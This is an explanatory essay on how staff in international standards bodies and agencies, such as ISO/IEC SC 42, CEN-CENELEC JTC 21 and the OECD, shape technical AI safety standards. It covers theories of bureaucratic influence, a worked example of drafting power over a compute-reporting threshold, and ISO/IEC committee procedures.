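# How staff in international bodies shape technical AI safety standards

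## Who does what when an AI safety standard is written

International rules for building and testing artificial intelligence (AI) come from several kinds of organisation, including standards committees, UN agencies, a network of government testing institutes and the European Commission. Governments or national standards bodies formally adopt most of these texts, but staff do much of the work of preparing drafts, finding experts, running consultations and judging whether the members agree. Researchers have long asked how much say this kind of work gives staff over the content of rules at the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they have decades of records to study. The public record on the AI bodies is thinner and consists mostly of membership lists, business plans, guidance documents and press notices, which show who holds which job but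 rarely who persuaded whom.

Several bodies had a role in producing EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission requested standards that would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request. They develop these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Danish standards body holds the committee's secretariat, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Experts who join the committee through their national standards bodies write the drafts, and the national bodies approve them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews the substance of each finished standard against the Act before it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026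 that it had published the reference to EN 18286, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es.

### Standards, protocols and reporting rules

A technical standard is a document, adopted by a recognised body, that specifies requirements, methods or terms for a product or process. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also requires consensus. Consensus here means adoption without sustained objection, rather than unanimity. Whoever chairs or manages the committee judges whether it has been reached, which is one reason it matters who holds that role.

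Most standards are voluntary when published, but Roberts and Ziosi describe several ways they stop being voluntary in practice. A legislature may refer to the standard in a law, a large customer may demand certification, or a government may base its own regulation on the international text, as a WTO agreement encourages it to do (with broad exceptions). The EU also has harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its approach meets the law's requirements. A paragraph in a harmonised standard can therefore matter to an engineering team nearly as much as a paragraph in the Act.

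*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". This covers which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the AI model and how to score its answers. Small choices in the protocol affect the results. Suppose two evaluators put the same hundred questions to the same model, ten times each. One counts a question as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, while the other averages across the attempts. Unless the model always succeeds or always fails on each question, the first evaluator will report a higher score, even though neither has made a mistake.

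The Network's guidance settles some of these choices and leaves others open. It recommends keeping scoring criteria and graders the same across models. It also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of questions (typically 70–80% of the items) and take the reported score from a separate set. Evaluators can decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off, as long as they document and justify the choice. The guidance covers only automatically graded tests, leaving out adversarial "red-team" testing, most questions peculiar to AI agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. It gives reasons for starting with automated tests, chiefly that new evaluators are likely to run them first, but does not identify which person or institute pressed for that choice.

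A compute-reporting rule legally requires a developer to tell an authority when a model's training compute passes a threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators or ministers adopt the rule, but someone must first propose the threshold and decide what counts toward it, including whether to count operations from abandoned training runs or later fine-tuning. These decisions help determine which developers have to report.

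In each case it helps to distinguish formal power from discretion and informal influence. Formal power is the right to decide under a written rule. Discretion is the range of choices staff can make without a specific instruction from the members. Informal influence is an effect staff have on an outcome that no written rule gives them the power to decide. An episode at JTC 21 shows how closely the three can be connected. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to set up a small drafting group of already-active experts to finish six of its most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The boards were using formal power, and whoever then chose the experts had discretion within the limits of the boards' request. If staff made or steered that choice, and the chosen experts wrote a different text from the one a wider group would have written, staff also had informal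 influence over the text.

### Seven bodies, and who pays their staff

The members of an international body are the governments or national standards bodies that formally adopt its decisions. Its secretariat is the permanent or seconded staff who run it during and between meetings. The terms "members" and "secretariat" fit some of the bodies below much better than others.

| Body | Members | Who employs the staff | What it produces | Does the product bind anyone? |
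|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | 49 participating and 26 observing national standards bodies | The US national standards body, with support from ISO's own managers | International AI standards and technical reports | No, unless a law or contract refers to them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | The Danish standards body | European AI standards, including harmonised ones | No, but a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity |
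| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments; companies also take part | The ITU itself | Technical recommendations | No, unless national law adopts them |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Governments of 38 mostly wealthy countries | The OECD itself | AI principles, policy guidance and reports | No; governments make a political commitment |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Each member's own institute or office | Best-practice guidance and joint tests | No |
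| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 individual experts | The UN Secretariat supports the panel | Scientific assessments | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | None of its own; it is part of the Commission | The European Commission | Guidance on, and supervision of, general-purpose AI models | The guidance does not; the AI Act does, and the Commission helps enforce it |

The ITU, the OECD and the UN employ international staff, who work for the organisation itself and, at least formally, do not owe their posts to any one government. Such organisations may also take seconded staff, whom a government or other employer lends for a fixed period and who normally expect to return. Host-state staff work for an institution in one member country that has agreed to run the secretariat for all the members.

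SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, depends on staff from the country that hosts its secretariat. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the secretariat, along with a programme manager and an editorial manager from ISO itself. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* page shows that one of the institute's senior directors is also secretary of the parent committee. Wael Diab has chaired SC 42 since it began and will do so until the end of 2027. ANSI is a private body rather than a government agency, and these appointments don't show that its employees favour American positions.

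Those employees do not write the standards alone. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the leadership team that carries out the agreed programme consists of the chair, the committee manager, the heads and secretariats of the subgroups, and the editors of individual documents. The committee also has more than 800 experts, about 250 of whom attend a plenary meeting. Experts usually join through national committees. Luxembourg's standards institute, for instance, offers local companies access to both SC 42 and JTC 21 through its national commission on AI, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). An argument about staff influence in these committees has to distinguish the people who manage the process from the experts who draft the text.

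The testing network has a still looser structure. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a forum of national institutes and government offices and provides for no secretariat. The Network took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The people who do the work are still employed by the members. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), says that Australia contributed to the Network's guidance through its own AI Safety Institute. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), credits the companion papers to the institutes of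 Singapore, Canada and France. Because the same institutes act as both secretariat and members, it makes more sense to ask whether the coordinating institute, or whichever institute drafts first, gets more of what it wants than the others do than to ask whether the secretariat swayed the members.

Of these bodies, the Commission is the least like a secretariat, because it has legal powers that ordinary secretariats lack. It proposes EU legislation, requests harmonised standards, and decides whether to list the finished standard in the Official Journal. When Commission officials reject a draft as incompatible with the AI Act, they are using formal power rather than hidden influence. But they do not control the final content of the laws they propose. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, as European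 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts.

These bodies also borrow from one another. JTC 21 identifies and adopts international standards, including SC 42's, so wording that an SC 42 editor settles in a process managed by ANSI can end up in a European standard with legal consequences, if JTC 21 and the Commission accept it. The Commission, the OECD, the ITU and the WTO are official liaison organisations of SC 42. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends a distributed system of this kind, arguing that overlap makes it resilient. That may well be right, but overlap also allows wording from a single early draft to spread to other bodies' standards, so it matters more who wrote that draft.

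### When a change counts as staff influence

Anyone claiming that staff influenced a standard has to show that the staff wanted something different from what the members wanted, that the members had not already asked for it, and that the outcome moved towards it. Evidence that staff were busy, senior or present does not show that they changed anything.

Several governments might ask a secretariat to draft guidance on record-keeping in AI tests, specifying only that evaluators should keep their logs. If the staff want evaluators to publish the logs, write this into the draft, and see it adopted, they have influenced the guidance. If one of the governments had proposed publication at the opening meeting, the staff would only have been writing down a member's idea. If the final text had gone back to "keep", they would have tried to influence it and failed. In practice, the outcome is more likely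 to be in between, perhaps a sentence advising evaluators to "consider" publication, which would justify only a claim that the staff had some influence.

Staff influence is seldom easy to isolate in real cases. In July 2026 Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, argued in public that international standards were the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports his remark and the launch that week of an international initiative to build a testing system around F.748.44, an ITU recommendation on benchmarking foundation models. The organisation moved in the direction a senior official favoured, but this evidence doesn't show that staff influenced the move. The same article reports that a Chinese state-backed research academy led the evaluation push, so what the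 staff wanted can't be separated from what an institute from a member state was already seeking.

Host-state staff make that separation harder still. If an ANSI employee and the American delegation both favoured a clause in an SC 42 draft, its adoption might show American influence exercised through a staff post. Crediting the staff would require evidence that they and their home country's delegation wanted different things. Companies also make influence harder to trace, since their employees sit among the experts. SC 42 gathers ideas for new work from national bodies, subgroup planning exercises, public workshops and liaison organisations, and a proposal may pass through several of these before a committee manager puts it on an agenda.

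Staff influence is hardest to judge when staff anticipate what members will accept. In the imagined guidance on logs, suppose the staff know that one powerful government would never agree to publication, so they leave it out. Nobody objects, and the members adopt the draft word for word. A researcher who compared the draft with the final text might conclude that the staff determined its content, when in fact the powerful government got its way without having to speak. It is just as easy to underestimate the staff. If they want publication, they may persuade a friendly delegation to propose it, and the minutes will then list it as the delegation's proposal.

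Some kinds of evidence reduce the problem. A draft that staff wrote before they knew the members' positions is better evidence than one they wrote afterwards. A proposal that members rejected at least shows what the staff wanted. It also helps if the staff change while the membership stays the same. But staff who have worked with the same delegations for years can often guess a position before anyone states it, and that guess won't appear in any archive.

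Much of the archive on AI standards is closed. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 standards experts partly because, at many institutions, the public cannot find out who proposed a standard or helped draft it. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how harmonised AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

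## Theories of why staff gain influence

A finished standard can match what the staff wanted for several reasons. The members may not have checked the draft closely, or they may have checked it and trusted the people who wrote it. A powerful government may also have wanted the same text. Political scientists have developed theories about each possibility, mostly by studying the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, UN agencies and the European Union. They have only begun to apply these theories to AI standards, so most of the theories' implications for AI committees are still predictions.

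### Delegation under imperfect monitoring

A client who hires a lawyer can't easily tell whether the lawyer is working hard, or whether the advice serves the lawyer's interests more than the client's. Economists developed principal-agent theory to analyse relationships like this, in which the client is the principal and the lawyer is the agent. *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, treats member governments as principals and international organisations as their agents. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal must be able to take back.

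*International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective* (Venzke, 2008) reviews several ordinary reasons governments delegate work to international staff. Specialists do repetitive technical work, such as drafting the OECD's model tax convention, better than diplomats can. Staff can report on whether each government is keeping its promises and propose a text when negotiators are stuck. They can also do things that would look bad if one government did them alone, such as making a loan to a poor country conditional on domestic reforms.

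Once governments have delegated a task, the staff may do something the governments didn't want. Hawkins and colleagues call this agency slack. It includes shirking, where staff put in too little effort, and slippage, where they move policy towards their own preferences. Governments can guard against both by choosing staff carefully, monitoring their work and punishing bad behaviour, but this takes time and money, and at some point preventing the slack is no longer worth it.

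Hawkins and colleagues use the word autonomy for the room to act that staff still have after members have set up their controls. Discretion is the latitude that members grant deliberately. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion but little autonomy. They could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other Security Council members pressed them constantly for particular results. The secretary of an AI committee could have little discretion but a lot of autonomy if the members gave narrow instructions, then received a 200-page draft a week before the meeting and had nobody free to read it.

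If the theory is right, staff should have more influence where their work is hard to check and hard to reverse. Their influence should shrink when members check that work more closely, for example by sending their own engineers to compare successive drafts.

It isn't always obvious who the principals are. ANSI, the American standards body, is one because it employs the staff of SC 42's secretariat. By the definition Hawkins and colleagues use, the committee's participating national bodies are also principals, but only if they can take the secretariat away from ANSI. Companies are third parties under this definition, although they may lobby the principals or approach the staff directly.

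The main objection is that the theory does not specify what staff want. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), point out that a lawyer has a career and interests apart from any one client, whereas governments often create an international organisation and write its mission statement, so it is unclear why its staff would want anything different from what those governments want. One traditional answer is that bureaucrats want bigger budgets and more territory, but Barnett and Finnemore note that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) opposed expanding their own organisations.

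Hawkins and colleagues accept that researchers must take staff preferences from some other theory. This is a serious gap in the study of AI standards, because slippage could go in opposite directions depending on what staff want. A committee secretary who wants to publish on time might favour vague wording that everyone can accept, while one who cares about the technology might press for exact test procedures.

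### What the right to draft is worth

An invented example shows how much staff can gain from drafting alone, without persuading or deceiving anyone. Five governments have to choose the amount of training compute at which a developer must report a model. Their preferred thresholds are 10^24, 10^24.5, 10^25, 10^25.5 and 10^26 FLOP. The staff want 10^24, which would require the most developers to report. The staff write the draft, and the governments can only accept or reject it.

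Distance here means the difference between exponents, so a tenfold difference in compute counts as one unit. Each member accepts the draft if it is at least as close to the member's preferred threshold as the outcome of rejection would be.

Suppose rejection is as bad as a threshold of 10^27. A member who prefers an exponent of *m* is 27 − *m* units away from the result of rejection. It will accept a draft up to that far below its preference, so the lowest exponent it accepts is *m* − (27 − *m*), or 2*m* − 27. If rejection is as bad as 10^28, the formula becomes 2*m* − 28.

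| Member's preferred exponent | Distance from rejection at 27 | Lowest exponent accepted if rejection equals 27 | Lowest exponent accepted if rejection equals 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 21 | 20 |
| 24.5 | 2.5 | 22 | 21 |
| 25 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| 25.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 23 |
| 26 | 1 | 25 | 24 |

Under majority rule with rejection at 27, the staff propose exactly what they want, 24 (10^24), and it passes. The first three members accept it, which is enough for a majority. The fourth is 1.5 units from both the draft and rejection, so it accepts too. Only the member at 26 refuses, because the draft is two units away and rejection is only one.

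Under consensus, which in this example means that every member must accept, the staff also need the member at 26. That member will accept an exponent no lower than 25, and all the others accept 25 as well, so the staff propose 10^25 and get it. The consensus rule leaves the staff worse off by one unit, which is a tenfold increase in the threshold.

If rejection is instead as bad as 10^28, the member at 26 is two units from both rejection and a draft at 24, so it accepts the draft. Every other member accepts 24 too, and the staff get 10^24 even under consensus. A veto gives a member little influence over the draft when the member considers rejection worse.

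The staff's advantage disappears if members can amend the draft freely by majority vote. Suppose the draft starts at 24 and somebody proposes 25. The members at 25, 25.5 and 26 vote for the change, the member at 24 votes against it, and the member at 24.5 is indifferent, so the amendment passes. No further amendment can then pass, because the members at 25, 25.5 and 26 would vote against any lower number and those at 24, 24.5 and 25 would vote against any higher one. The result is the median preference, 10^25, whatever the staff first wrote.

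Staff keep some of their power if members may propose amendments but need consensus to adopt them. With a draft at 25, the member who prefers 24 would block any increase and the member who prefers 26 would block any decrease, so the draft would survive. A drafter's power therefore depends on how amendments pass as well as on whether members may propose them.

The example assumes that staff know every member's preference and how each regards failure. If they wrongly believed that rejection was as bad as a threshold of 10^28 when it was really as bad as 10^27, they would propose 10^24 under consensus and the draft would fail. Cautious staff would propose a slightly higher threshold. The example also leaves out that real members can send a draft back with instructions, or concede on a threshold in return for something else.

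Trade negotiations offer a partial parallel. Venzke describes how the secretariat drafted a text during a persistent deadlock in the Uruguay Round, the talks that produced the WTO, and how that text became the reference point for discussion. No formal rule gave the secretariat this job, though at least some governments went along with it. The text fit the organisation's prevailing objectives. This case supports the idea that deadlock gives drafters a chance to exert influence, but it doesn't establish how far the text departed from what the governments would have agreed on their own.

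### Authority from expertise and apparent neutrality

The five governments in the example never change their minds, but Barnett and Finnemore are more interested in how staff affect what governments think. They developed their account in the 1999 article and a book, *Rules for the World* (2004), drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's work on bureaucracy.

One theory holds that international staff have authority because they act through impersonal rules and procedures, which people in modern societies tend to regard as legitimate, and because they have training, experience and information that others lack. Both sources of authority work partly by making decisions look apolitical. People are more willing to defer to an official who seems to be applying a rule or reporting a finding than to one who is openly pursuing a goal. UN peacekeeping officials, for instance, worked hard to show that they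 were not the instrument of any great power, because they believed their influence depended on it.

Staff with this kind of authority can influence a decision before anyone votes by defining the categories. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, uses legal and operational definitions that strongly affect whether someone counts as a refugee, an economic migrant or a displaced person. The World Bank had criteria for distinguishing peasants from farmers and day labourers, and treated only some of these groups as having knowledge relevant to development. Officials can defend a definition as technical even when people's lives depend on it.

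Venzke gives the example of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, which had to decide whether to allow names in scripts other than Latin. The decision was partly about engineering, but also about whose languages people could use in a web address. Writers of AI standards make similar choices when they define a "high-risk" system or decide what counts as a correct answer in a test.

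Expert authority can greatly increase drafting power. In the earlier case where rejection is as bad as a threshold of 10^27 and every member must accept, suppose the staff persuade the member who prefers 10^26 that 10^25.5 would be better. The lowest exponent that member accepts falls from 25 to 24, since 2 × 25.5 − 27 = 24. Changing one member's preferred exponent by half a unit therefore lets the staff lower the final exponent by a whole unit. They could also have got 10^24 by convincing that member that rejection would be as bad as 10^28.

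If Barnett and Finnemore are right, officials should defer most to bodies they regard as expert and impartial, especially when they cannot check the advice themselves. Closer monitoring need not reduce this kind of influence, because members may read a draft closely and still trust the staff who wrote it. A government with its own AI testing institute should be harder to sway, because it can check the advice. Survey experiments can test parts of this by showing officials the same advice under different organisations' names.

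Deference is hard to distinguish from agreement. A minister who follows a secretariat's advice may already have heard the same thing from the country's own scientists. The theory also gives limited guidance on when authority will fail. Barnett and Finnemore say that it explains how certain behaviour becomes possible or probable, but does not produce laws of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow". A review of *Rules for the World* in the *Central European Journal of International and Security Studies* found that the book's historical method sometimes did not fully capture its arguments about autonomy, authority and power.

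### Informal control by powerful states

Staff who look independent may have their freedom because it suits a powerful government. Stone makes this argument about the IMF in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), where he tries to explain how the United States controls an organisation in which, he notes, it has only 17 per cent of the votes.

Stone argues that a government that can get much of what it wants alone, or through another forum, cannot credibly promise to obey rules that hurt it badly. The other members want to keep it involved, so they tolerate informal procedures that let it have its way when it cares enough. If it uses them too often, the organisation loses legitimacy and becomes less useful to everyone, including the powerful state. Stone therefore expects formal rules to govern ordinary business and powerful states to use informal influence when the stakes are high.

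A strong secretariat can be interpreted in more than one way. Stone describes an IMF with a weak Executive Board, where member governments are represented, and a strong management with a lot of delegated authority. He sees this arrangement as a back channel through which the United States can control the Fund without winning a formal vote, whereas a principal-agent theorist might see a board that has lost control of its staff.

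The threshold example can fit his argument with one change. Suppose that failure is as bad as 10^28 for four of the members, but the member at 26 is a powerful state that could write its own reporting rule. For that state, failure is only half a unit worse than its ideal, so it will accept nothing below 25.5. Under consensus, the staff now have to propose 10^25.5 instead of 10^24, a threshold about 32 times higher. The powerful state may never have had to make a threat, because it is enough that the staff know what it could do.

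Staff could behave this way because they dislike seeing their drafts rejected, even if they share none of that state's views. As with the imagined guidance on logs, the records would then contain little evidence of which government decided the outcome.

This theory can explain too much. If the powerful state intervenes, the stakes must have been high, and if it stays silent, either it didn't care or the staff had already given it what it wanted. Stone deals with this by predicting that intervention in the IMF should occur when the United States seeks an exception to the rules for an important country that urgently needs money. He tests these claims statistically against the Fund's records of loan conditions. Running the same test on an AI committee would require a comparable record of exceptions and an independent measure of which clauses each government considered vital.

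The IMF may also be an unusual model for AI bodies, since one member had far more power there than any other. Stone finds that where no single member dominates, as in the European Union, a few major states share and negotiate informal control. An AI committee with several strong members might resemble the EU more than the IMF. Its staff might have more room to act when those members disagree, or less if each can threaten to leave.

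### Steering organisations that staff do not command

Staff can also seek influence over a text that another organisation is writing. Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and their co-authors call this orchestration. The orchestrator enlists an intermediary that shares some of its goals and steers it by persuasion and support. The intermediary takes part voluntarily, and its authority doesn't come from the orchestrator. The orchestrator therefore cannot take that authority away, as a principal could if it had delegated the authority to an agent.

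*European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) applies the theory to AI standards. It studies how the European Commission tries to control CEN and CENELEC, the telecommunications standards institute ETSI, and the international bodies ISO and IEC. EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as developers of harmonised standards. ISO and IEC have agreements with the European system but do not get their authority from the EU.

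The Commission can influence standards bodies by providing money or staff, endorsing a standard, arranging meetings or trying to shape a committee's agenda. It can also withdraw support, attach conditions to it or criticise an organisation in public. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the choice depends on the Commission's relationship with each body, along a continuum from legal control to informal persuasion.

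They find that the Commission intervened on AI in ways the EU itself admits were exceptional, including by taking an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. This is rare direct evidence about AI standards. The researchers used policy documents, public events, ten interviews and many less formal conversations. Most of the people they spoke to would only talk freely off the record, which makes some of the claims hard for outsiders to check.

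Persuasion is also hard to isolate in the Commission's case, because the Commission has legal power in reserve. An expert who gives way to a Commission official in a working group may find the argument convincing, or may expect the Commission to refuse the finished standard otherwise. A secretariat without such powers, like the OECD's, would be a cleaner test. If the theory holds, its staff should make up for their lack of formal power by convening experts, lending people and endorsing other bodies' work, and their preferred wording should appear in texts they had no authority to draft.

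Orchestrators choose partners who already share their goals. If OECD staff encourage a standards committee to adopt a definition its experts favoured anyway, the encouragement may have changed nothing. Hennessy and Mügge raise a different problem, that the line between an agent and an intermediary is often unclear. They place the two on a continuum, which fits the EU's untidy relationships with the standards bodies better than a strict division would. But the continuum also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of pressure and support fits somewhere on it.

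### Formal autonomy and working habits

Two secretariats with the same formal powers may behave differently. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes structural autonomy, which is what an organisation's structure allows its staff to do, from administrative style, which is what the staff routinely try to do.

One index of staff autonomy has eight indicators, each scored from 0 to 1. Four concern whether staff can form their own preferences: the extent to which they come from the same countries, how many have permanent contracts, whether the organisation recruits its leaders from inside, and whether it has its own research units. The other four concern whether staff can act on those preferences: control of the agenda, power to impose sanctions, staff numbers and sources of money. For example, an organisation scores 1 for agenda control if its head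 prepares the draft agenda and nobody can remove an item before the meeting.

The scores for administrative style cover nine activities across the life of a policy, such as raising new issues, building support and promoting the result. An "entrepreneurial" secretariat looks for problems and pushes its own solutions, while a "servant" secretariat waits for requests and carries them out. The scores come from interviews with 124 people at nine organisations between 2015 and 2017.

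The two scores often diverged. UNHCR had little formal autonomy and depended on a small group of donor governments, but its staff said they were willing to confront those donors, usually "behind the scenes". The International Labour Organization (ILO), UNESCO, the OECD and, less clearly, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had considerable autonomy and a servant style. The IMF combined high autonomy with an entrepreneurial style. One IMF official described telling reluctant governments, "you are the only ones not doing this". None of the nine clearly combined low autonomy with a servant style, although the OSCE came closest. Bauer and colleagues suggest that weak secretariats may become entrepreneurial to justify their existence, but they would need more cases to test this.

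Their findings suggest that influence should not be judged from an organisation chart. A committee secretariat with a few employees would get the index's lowest score for personnel, which goes to any organisation with fewer than 500 staff per policy field. An energetic secretary could still work the way UNHCR does, and a large secretariat might do little with its powers.

The interviews record how staff see themselves, or how they are willing to describe themselves to a researcher. An ILO official said, "we are the pen holders, we do as told". That may be true, but it is also what Barnett and Finnemore would expect to hear from staff whose authority depends on seeming neutral. The threshold example suggests that whoever writes a draft can have a lot of influence when members find it hard to amend.

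Bauer and colleagues say they measure the potential for influence, not influence itself. The OECD interviews took place in February 2015, before the organisation adopted its AI principles, so the "servant" label may not fit the people who now run its AI work.

### Staff who help to design new bodies

Most of these accounts begin with an organisation that already exists. Johnson and Urpelainen, in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), look at the earlier stage, when governments are creating one. They observe that staff from existing organisations regularly help design new ones. Tana Johnson's book *Organizational Progeny* (2014) covers the same subject.

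While a new body is being set up, staff can affect the rules that will later limit them or their successors. They may propose who appoints its head, who pays for it, or how members can overrule its advice. A few words in the founding document could determine whether its secretariat prepares first drafts for the next twenty years.

Ordinary principal-agent reasoning implies that governments should give less latitude to staff they disagree with. Johnson and Urpelainen report that international staff sometimes gain discretion over design even while openly opposing what governments want. They argue that governments offer this discretion in return for help from reluctant experts they need. If so, broad discretion could reflect staff's bargaining power and does not prove that governments and staff agreed.

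Staff at existing international organisations often appear to help design new ones. Barnett and Finnemore, citing earlier research, noted in 1999 that other international organisations had created most of the newer ones. But governments choose whom to consult, and they may invite staff whose ideas they already like. Evidence that governments initially resisted and later adopted a staff proposal for the structure of an AI body would help support Johnson's argument in that case.

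### Telling the accounts apart

All these theories can explain cases in which members adopted what the staff wanted. They differ more when a powerful member objects.

| Account | If a powerful member objects | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent theory | Staff lose if the member can have the draft checked and corrected, but may win if the members are divided or failure would be costly | Members check drafts much more closely, and staff get just as much of what they want |
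| Expert authority | Staff may still win by persuading the other members, or the objecting government's own officials | Officials are no more likely to accept advice from a body they trust than from one they don't |
| Stone's informal control | Staff give way if the issue matters enough to that member | Staff repeatedly defeat a leading state on issues it had already identified as vital |
| Orchestration | Staff take the proposal to another organisation and support it there | The other organisation would have adopted the same text without their help |

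One victory over a powerful objector would not show that staff had persuaded anyone they were right, because the voting rule may explain it. In the threshold example, the member who prefers 10^26 objects to the staff's 10^24 but is outvoted under majority rule. Under consensus, the same member accepts 10^24 if failing to agree would be as bad as a threshold of 10^28, because the alternative is no better.

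The evidence of expert authority would be stronger if a government that objected to the draft could have blocked it, had a tolerable alternative, and changed its position after hearing the staff's technical case. A researcher would still have to rule out a private deal in which that government conceded one clause to win another. The timing of the change would help, as would an account from someone in the delegation, although delegates may prefer to say that the evidence convinced them.

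A defeat for the staff can also have more than one explanation. Members may have caught the staff departing from their instructions and corrected them, as principal-agent theory allows, or the staff may have yielded to one government's informal power. It would help to compare how staff respond when strong and weak members raise similar objections in a committee where each has one vote. If staff rewrite the draft for the strong member but not for the weak one, formal rules can't explain the difference. Stone's theory could, provided that the weaker member's objection was just as well argued and met no more opposition from the rest of the committee.

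## Standards committees in their written procedures and in interviews

Each country has one vote in a joint committee of ISO and IEC, so Luxembourg's objection to an AI standard formally counts as much as an American one. But much of the work happens before anyone votes, when a handful of officers decide which objections need more than a written reply. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations, describes who those officers are and what they may do. It applies to every committee, so it shows what powers officers in SC 42 have, but not how they have used them. Europe offers better evidence of conduct, because researchers have interviewed people from JTC 21 and the EU's Ombudsman has made the Commission answer questions in writing.

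### The people who run an ISO/IEC committee

The national standards body that holds a committee's secretariat appoints a committee manager, who sets the agenda, circulates documents, records decisions and prepares drafts for comment and voting. For SC 42, that body is ANSI. The secretariat also nominates the chair, whom the parent committee's participating members must approve by a two-thirds majority. Twelve months before a chair's term ends, ISO's Central Secretariat asks the committee's secretariat whether it wants to nominate someone new or propose an extension. Wael Diab's term as chair of SC 42 runs to the end of 2027, so the Central Secretariat should ask ANSI around the end of 2026. The Directives encourage, but do not require, ANSI to consider a candidate from another country.

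Working groups of experts draft the standards. A convenor runs each group, a project leader manages each document, and a project editor keeps the text up to date. One person may do all three jobs, because the Directives allow the convenor to serve as project leader and give the project leader the editor's duties when the committee appoints no editor. That person writes the text, runs the discussion of it and tells the parent committee whether the group agrees.

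Secretariats, chairs, convenors, project leaders and editors must act in a "purely international capacity" and set aside any national position. The clauses that impose this duty do not mention an employer's position, so they do not require a company engineer who convenes a group to set aside the company's position. A separate code of ethics and conduct, however, binds everyone who takes part. The experts whom a country nominates also serve in a personal capacity, not as its delegates.

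### From a proposal to a published standard

A standard normally goes through six stages under the ISO/IEC rules.

| Stage | Who works on the text | Who decides whether it goes forward | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The proposer, who should supply a first draft or at least an outline | Participating members, by a two-thirds majority of those voting | 12-week ballot |
| Preparatory | The project leader, the editor and the working group's experts | The working group, by consensus | None fixed |
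| Committee | The secretariat compiles members' comments, and the working group usually discusses them | The chair, after consulting the committee manager | 8 weeks for comments |
| Enquiry | The working group deals with comments after the vote | All national bodies vote, and the chair then chooses the next step | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Nobody may make technical changes | All national bodies, by vote | 6-week ballot |
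| Publication | The Central Secretariat corrects errors, and the committee manager and project leader check the result | No further decision | 6 weeks |

A national body can propose a new standard, and so can the committee's secretariat, the chief executive of ISO or IEC, another committee, or an outside organisation with the right kind of liaison status. Staff can therefore propose a subject openly, without finding a friendly delegation to do it for them. The chair and secretariat also check proposals before the ballot and may attach comments and recommendations to the proposal form.

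A proposal needs a two-thirds majority and, in a committee of SC 42's size, a promise of experts from at least five of the countries that voted for it. If 40 participating members voted for or against, 27 would have to approve, but work could begin with experts from only five of those 27. Other members may add experts if they have any available. The proposal also sets the document's scope, and widening it later takes another two-thirds vote, so whoever wrote the proposal has a lasting effect on what the group can discuss.

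Once drafting starts, the editor must follow the group's instructions, which may be fairly loose. Suppose the experts agree that a standard on AI testing needs "something on keeping records". The editor has to decide whether developers *shall* keep records (a requirement) or *should* keep them (a recommendation). The editor also has to decide how long the records should be kept. The other experts can object at the next meeting. If nobody does, the editor's wording goes to the members as the group's own.

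After the full committee has commented on a draft, the secretariat has four weeks to compile the comments. After consulting the chair and the project leader, the committee manager then proposes to hold a meeting, circulate a revised draft or go straight to the enquiry stage. The committee has to respond to every comment but need not accept any. If the manager proposes to go ahead without a meeting, two participating members can force one by objecting within eight weeks. A country that objects alone therefore has to find an ally, which is presumably easier for a large delegation with people in several working groups.

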